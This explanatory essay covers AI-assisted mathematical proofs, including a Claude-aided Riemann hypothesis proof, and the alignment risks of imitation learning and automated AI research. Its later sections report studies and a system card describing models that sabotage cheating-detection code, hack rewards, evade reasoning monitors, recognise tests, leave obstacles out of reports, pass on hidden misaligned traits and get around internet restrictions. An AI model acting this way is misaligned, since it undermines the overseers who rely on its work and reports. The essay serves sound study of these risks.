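Mathematics has the longest record of claimed AI discoveries, but the early ones turned out to be less significant than they first seemed. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and OpenAI claimed in 2025 that GPT-5 had helped solve ten of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the model had found existing solutions on the web that had been overlooked. Aristotle, a model from the company Harmonic, then solved an easier version of problem 124 in six hours. Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known theorem.

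Announcements also leave out failures, so a fixed list of problems is a better guide to how often AI succeeds. In the official run, AI solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath.

Much bigger results followed in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) lists results on a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May, on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September, and hundreds more at once in October. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October, though Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.

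It is unclear how many of the manuscripts are correct. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he checked all the Lean proofs OpenAI provided for internal consistency, without understanding any of them. A consistent proof may still prove something other than what its manuscript claims, and OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Number theory* reports that by mid-October human experts had unpacked one result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs.

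The full Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from an estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had developed with Claude. A day later, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on the proof.

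Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone also has to check that the statement expresses the real problem. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the library's version of the hypothesis. Within days, researchers at Anthropic cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

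The result is therefore very probably correct, but as of early December no journal had published a complete account that people can read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Mathematicians are also examining an unfinished 900-page proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI over nearly 12 years.

### Did the proof need a new idea?

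Before the proof appeared, many mathematicians would have given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed a new idea. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". In October he still thought the problem was beyond AI and suggested 2050 for a proof by people and AI together. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic also did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

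The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador notes that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. A very long proof is also likely to touch more fields than a short one. Still, his map is consistent with reports that the proof draws on a wide range of modern number theory and uses methods from a related problem that mathematicians solved decades ago.

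Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had a different first impression. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had toyed with, but the new proof looked "completely different". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and leading user of Lean, said people didn't yet know why the theorem was true. Until they do, nobody can say with confidence how much of the proof is new.

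By Alpöge's account, Claude did more than clerical work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says he chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps he had not fully mastered. One step involved a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity X, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

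A toy version shows why the length matters. Suppose a chain of m lifts limits the error R in the count of primes up to x by

$$mR \le x + m^2, \quad\text{so}\quad R \le \frac{x}{m} + m$$

If x is a million, a chain of 10 lifts only limits the error to about 100,000, and so does a chain of 100,000 lifts. A chain of 1,000, the square root of a million, limits it to 2,000, which is about as small as the hypothesis requires. Finding the best length is easy given the inequality. Proving that such a trade-off exists is harder and took most of the mathematics.

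If the proof recombines known methods, the experts were wrong about what the problem required. They may be wrong about general intelligence too, because people evidently can't tell in advance whether a hard problem needs a new idea or an unusually wide combination of old ones. If the proof contains a new idea, it refutes the claim that systems trained on human work can't help to produce one. Either result weakens the objection, at least in mathematics.

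### Who had the idea?

In other cases, people disagree about whether the idea came from AI. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have helped with the analysis, but the case is poor evidence that AI can find something nobody had noticed.

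OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, and reportedly put 10,000 agents on it. One of the rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said OpenAI had used the same approach he and Alpöge were pursuing with the help of Codex and Claude. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. The company strongly denies this.

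A clearer example of recombination came in late 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a proof that used techniques from another part of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt, who posed the problem to GPT-5, published his prompts and labelled each paragraph of the paper as written by a human or by AI, so readers can check who contributed what.

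### Search without understanding

The Riemann proof shows that people and AI can reach a correct result before anybody understands it. The proof checker Lean made this possible because a reliable test can partly replace insight, as in evolution. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments, and only time is lost when Lean rejects them.

General intelligence has no such test. A developer might check 10,000 candidate proofs in a few hours on ordinary computers, but if testing a new learning method takes a $1 million training run, testing 10,000 would cost $10 billion. If the method also helps tiny models that cost $100 to train, the same search would cost $1 million. So this reply depends on whether the missing idea would noticeably improve small models too.

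A good idea may also look bad at first. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many tasks for decades, until researchers had enough data and computing power to train large ones. A search in 1995 that kept only the methods with the best scores would probably have discarded them. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents in its archive for this reason, but anyone with limited computing power has to choose which low-scoring ones to keep.

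*Understanding AI* suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI research is partly such a field, since a better training algorithm consists of mathematics and code, but whether that algorithm leads to general ability is an empirical question.

### Models that know only the past

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed cutting off the training text at 1911 and asking the model for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

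Several groups have built models of this kind. Researchers in Zurich trained a family called Ranke-4B, with 4 billion weights, on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cutoffs as early as 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. When they showed it examples of Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years after the model's cutoff, it could write a few very simple programs, most of them one-liners or small changes to the examples.

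No model of this kind is known to have reached a major later discovery by itself. This is weak evidence about current systems, because talkie learned from less than a fiftieth as much text as DeepSeek's base model for R1, and there may not be enough surviving old text to train on much more. A success would also be hard to interpret, because misdated documents can bring later writing into the training text, and a question such as whether mass could bend space already contains much of the answer.

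Tests of smaller discoveries have gone better. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple program on materials science abstracts to represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. They then looked for materials whose numbers resembled those of "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn heat into electricity. When they used only abstracts from before a given year, the program's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics in the next five years. The program ranked one of the best thermoelectrics now known among its top five suggestions four years before anyone published on it as a thermoelectric.

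The program found new members of a category that people had already defined. General relativity required changing what "space" and "gravity" meant, and the materials experiment involved no comparable change.

### Choosing what to work on

People posed the famous problems that AI has helped to solve. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years before the proof, and generations of mathematicians had established that it mattered. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) argues that producing proofs may no longer be a significant bottleneck in mathematics. If so, deciding what is worth proving becomes a larger part of the work.

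LeCun expects people to keep that role, even if AI becomes better than they are at solving individual problems. He compares people and AI to an adviser and a PhD student, and says people will go on choosing because the tools exist to serve them. That is a reason for people to set the goals, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't. He also thinks machines can have a form of curiosity, by taking actions whose results they can't predict confidently, as babies do when they drop toys from a high chair. But uncertainty is a poor measure of importance. A machine that looked only for surprises might watch static on an untuned television forever, because the next pattern is always unpredictable.

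People have already chosen the goal of the last step, but AI would have to choose which approach deserves years of work. The closest evidence on whether it can comes from experiments on research ideas. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford had more than 100 natural language processing researchers write or review ideas for new projects. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from AI, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

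The Stanford group then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random, each spending over 100 hours on one. After reviewers saw the finished projects, ratings fell much further for the AI's ideas than for the experts', and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures. The AI was better at producing ideas that sounded new than ideas that worked well when carried out. Similarly, the agents that wrote whole papers could do the engineering but did not satisfy the original authors. The ideas came from a model released in 2024, so current systems may do considerably better.

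## What are the risks of imitation, and of letting AI build its successors?

People at Stanford had to spend over 100 hours carrying out each of the AI's research ideas to find out that many were weak. A company that lets AI systems build their successors can't check everything that thoroughly, so it has to trust those systems. Some researchers think that training on human behaviour makes AI easier to trust.

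### Starting from human values

Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Quintin Pope, who works on it, thinks imitation makes the task easier. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he points out that the brain and a language model both learn mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct the result. The people who developed language models were mostly looking for something that worked on text, so he takes the resemblance as a sign that few methods of learning produce powerful minds. Since the training data also comes mainly from people, he expects the systems to be more like us than we would guess from the vast range of possible minds.

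Yudkowsky often argues from evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who want ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could only shape how people learn and what their brains find rewarding. It had no direct control over what people came to want, whereas gradient descent changes the network that holds an AI's goals. In his view, people like ice cream because eating it triggers rewards, so his lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

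Pope also thinks some goals are much easier to teach than others. Yudkowsky had given the example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Nobody has copied a strawberry this way, so there are no examples to learn from. But the training text is full of people treating each other decently, and an imitator can learn from those examples even though nobody can define decency.

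A commenter on *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* replied with Yudkowsky's older argument that children learn kindness from kind parents because they are born with a way of learning values from the people around them. The same upbringing might have a very different effect on a machine that learns in some other way. Claude's odd method of adding two numbers is a small example of how a system can learn from human text without learning to think as people do.

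Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that:

1. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and let everybody die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.
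3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.
4. So it probably won't do this.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that an imitator must be able to plan if it is to predict people who plan, and that its planning routine might decide to seize power. They reply that making a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict how an engineer will go about building a computer factory, the routine may work out which emails the engineer should send, but nothing in the imitator then sends them.

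Another argument is that a network might contain a routine with its own goals, which imitates people during training so that gradient descent doesn't change it, and pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network would also need to contain an accurate imitator, and that the routine would do nothing during training except approve the imitator's output. Gradient descent would therefore tend to replace the routine with something that improves the predictions. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

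Their third premise is the weakest. Nobody has been in a position to take over the world, so the records of human behaviour don't show what a person would do with that much power. A system that runs in a million copies, each much faster than a person, will also face choices that no writer has faced. The taxi network predicted ordinary routes almost perfectly but failed when researchers forced it off them.

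### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with a guarantee that covers unfamiliar situations. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator choose. It then takes seriously only the most probable models, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

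$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

Here a is an action, h is everything that has happened so far, and Π^α is the set of models the imitator treats as plausible. A smaller α lets more models into the set. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide with the remaining probability.

Suppose a program is learning to handle an office manager's email, and it takes two models of the manager seriously:

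| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Forward | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Delete the archive | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the manager | – | – | 40% |

The program won't delete the archive by itself as long as it takes seriously a model on which the manager never would.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often. They also proved that if the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause some disaster, there is an upper limit on the chance that the imitator causes it. Unlike the guarantees for DAgger, this guarantee doesn't assume that the program can start again after a crash.

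They tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, and about 12,000 of them called for a recommendation. On average, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times and made the other 96% or so of the recommendations itself. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

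The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that the imitator's list includes the true description of the demonstrator. The second is that someone chooses an α small enough that the imitator is unlikely to discard that description, which requires estimating how probable it was at the start. The third is that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The third can also fail. For example, a customer may react differently to an email after learning that a machine wrote it.

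The guarantee is also extremely loose. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking. If all the models start out equally likely, the limit in the restaurant example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The limit on disasters contains the same number. Judging by the simulated clients, the design may still be useful, but nobody can run the full version on anything as complicated as a language model.

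### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a system becomes like people by learning to predict them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an essay on their book's website, they extend Yudkowsky's comparison of a predictor to an actress. The actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, her predictions would get worse, and anyone adjusting her brain to improve them would undo the drunkenness.

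Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people sometimes predict anger by feeling a little angry themselves, which works because human brains are built alike. They expect a language model to find other ways to predict people, since it starts out with nothing like a human brain. They say that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be giving a performance.

The example works best for states that interfere with prediction, such as drunkenness. Kindness doesn't make anyone worse at guessing the next word, so gradient descent wouldn't remove it for that reason. The example also doesn't show whether a performance is dangerous. An actress who plays a kind nurse in every situation, even when nobody is watching, will treat her patients well whatever she feels, so the danger is that she might drop the role.

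Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with parables and analogies instead of evidence. Experiments do offer some evidence on how easily a model stops playing its role.

### Insecure code and a change of character

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

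It didn't happen when they trained the model on secure code, or on examples where the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class, even though the code in those examples was just as flawed. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a certain phrase. The model then gave hostile answers only when the request included it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

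The eight questions were chosen to bring out the effect, and the rate was much lower on a broader set. Even so, Pope is right that these models pick up human concepts, since GPT-4o seems to have connected secret sabotage with general malice much as a person would. But human writing also describes many villains, and a model that has learned to predict them can start to act like one after very little further training.

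Researchers at OpenAI found support for this explanation later that year. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters and that increased when they trained the model on bad advice. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour, so the problem can be fixed with little extra training once somebody notices it.

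### Traits passed on through numbers

People may not be able to tell from reading one model's output that another model trained on it will pick up a trait. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

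Dangerous traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers didn't contain a hidden message that any reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and a small change Δ has made the teacher love owls. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output depends on the weights. If gradient descent reduces the squared difference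 with a small step of size η, it changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Usually it moves the student a little closer, and the student picks up the teacher's preference for owls along with its other traits.

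Researchers have since reproduced the effect in small open models from Alibaba and Google. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that uses less computation because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. The study used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. If the explanation is right, hidden traits are less of a risk for companies that train all of a model's weights.

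### What reinforcement learning does to the safety case

Pope assumed in this argument that reinforcement learning would play a relatively small part in training. It now plays a much larger one, and it trains the model to do whatever scores best, whether or not a person would do it.

Developers often try to keep the benefits of imitation by penalizing the model for departing from its base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose a base model gives a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning teaches the model to take it every time. The penalty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the developers allow an average departure of 0.01 bits per token, the model can take this action once every 1,000 tokens without exceeding the limit.

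*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that more training data would hardly help, at least with an ideal imitator. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator has to give some probability to the hypothesis that the demonstrator behaves normally until that event and then does whatever earns the most reward, because that hypothesis fits all the past data as well as the truth does. Under Legg and Hutter's rule, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. If describing the switch takes 100 bits, the model can start pursuing reward above all else with a total penalty of about 100 bits. If the model is allowed a penalty of 0.01 bits per token, that allowance adds up to 100 bits after 10,000 tokens.

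Real networks are not ideal imitators. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to an open language model, the trained model exploited the fact that the base model does not readily rule out simple behaviour, as they had predicted. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. In theory, replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that asks for help could solve the problem, because that imitator gives deleting the archive a probability of zero, which makes the penalty for deleting it infinite.

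A November 2025 study at Anthropic came closer to how companies train their models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated.

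The researchers had made cheating easier to learn than usual. Still, this is the mistake Pope warned against, and developers can make it without noticing whenever a test rewards something slightly different from what they want.

### When a model works on its successor

A model that sabotages code in an AI laboratory can do more harm than one that sabotages an ordinary program, because it can affect every later model. OpenAI describes this danger in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published account of the model's abilities and risks. In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about experiments. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if it got past automated checks and human review, it could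 compromise the safety measures for future models.

The second danger the card lists is that research agents might obtain passwords or a model's weights and run without authorization. The first danger is harder to detect because it doesn't require the model to do anything outside its job.

AI systems can mislead researchers even without bad intentions. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who isn't told that half the test runs crashed may base the next experiment on a false result. A colleague may find the mistake within days if there is only one such report, but if there are thousands a week, researchers will probably need other AI systems to read them.

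The tests that might reveal a problem are also becoming less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at getting around monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape. He credits OpenAI with reporting some of its setbacks plainly but doesn't expect its precautions to be enough when they matter most.

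Subliminal learning would be another way for traits to pass from one generation of models to the next. Companies already train models on text written by earlier ones, and they often build several versions on the same base model, the condition under which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. Training a new base model from scratch would probably prevent this, though the old model could still influence the new one through the code and data it prepared.

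Faster research gives people less time to find such problems. If each generation has a 3% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that every check misses, the chance of at least one such flaw within three years is about 9% with one generation a year and about 31% with four. The actual risk could grow faster than this if a flawed model helps write the checks for the next one, or more slowly if AI improves the checks as much as it improves everything else.

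Outside review takes time as well. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic before it could estimate how fast the company was progressing. If a company produced a new generation every three months, a review of that length would end just before the next model arrived. If progress accelerated as some versions of the growth model predict, the review would be out of date before it ended.

### Could AI solve alignment too?

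If AI speeds up all research, it might speed up alignment research too. Jan Leike, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, argued in a 2022 essay that people only have to build one system that does alignment research better than they do, and that they can trust with that job, rather than work out how to align every future system themselves. Such a system wouldn't have to be far more capable than people, which should make it easier to align than a superintelligence. Leike also thought that checking research is much easier than producing it, so people could supervise work they couldn't have done themselves.

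In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both men left, so the project's failure is not much evidence about whether the idea can work.

Critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares find it circular to rely on AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy. People could trust that research only if they could tell whether the AI doing it was trustworthy, and by then they would have solved a large part of the problem. An AI clever enough to find a solution that human researchers have missed may also be clever enough to convince them of a false one.

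The objection is weaker where people can check the work without trusting whoever did it. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts correct proofs and rejects false ones regardless of who wrote them. Some alignment research can be checked in a somewhat similar way. A researcher can test a new lie-detection method on models deliberately trained to lie and count how many of the lies it catches. But nobody can safely test how a powerful system will behave once it could get away with anything, which is the most important question.

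Even a good test can mislead if AI produces enough ideas. Suppose automated researchers propose 1,000 safety methods, of which 20 work, and a test passes all 20 but also 5% of the other 980. Then 69 methods pass, and only 29% of those work. If the researchers are trying to get bad methods through, that share will be lower.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what the plan requires in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). People must be able to evaluate the work well enough to train AI to do it and to use the results. The AI must not be scheming, which means secretly working toward its own goals and sabotaging research that threatens them. There must also be enough time, money and computing power to do the research before much more dangerous systems arrive.

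Carlsmith thinks the first condition is much easier to meet for experiments than for conceptual work, such as judging whether a safety argument for a future system leaves anything out. Experts often disagree about such arguments, and experiments can't settle them. He suggests automating experimental work first and using it to learn how to detect scheming and evaluate harder research. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, because the AI would start with work people can check, and its results would help them check the harder work. But this takes time, so Carlsmith's third condition may be the hardest to meet if companies are racing.

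A study from August 2026 offers some encouragement, because automated researchers mitigated ten failures in AI behaviour that had been picked in advance. This work is useful, and a company could hand much of it over to AI. But somebody already knew about all ten failures, and discovering a failure is often most of the difficulty. In the experiments on insecure code and lists of numbers, the fix was fairly easy to imagine once researchers had discovered the problem. The study also provides no evidence about an automated researcher that tries to hide its own failures.

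### The dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

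The first step is the easiest because a company can take it without falling behind. Slowing down is harder, because a company that is three months ahead of its rivals and pauses for six will lose its lead, and the public may be no safer if a less careful company takes its place. This is why Amodei asked for coordination, and also why a government that fears losing to China has a reason to refuse.

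Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Delaying a release protects the public from that model, but it doesn't prevent research corruption inside the company, because the company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

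President Trump rejected the idea more firmly. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Its measures don't limit how fast the companies develop AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

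Companies have paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused a large reinforcement learning run until new safety and security requirements were in place, restarted it on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after its agents got around restrictions on their internet access. Companies paused in response to particular problems and decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is for October, the month after Amodei's essay.
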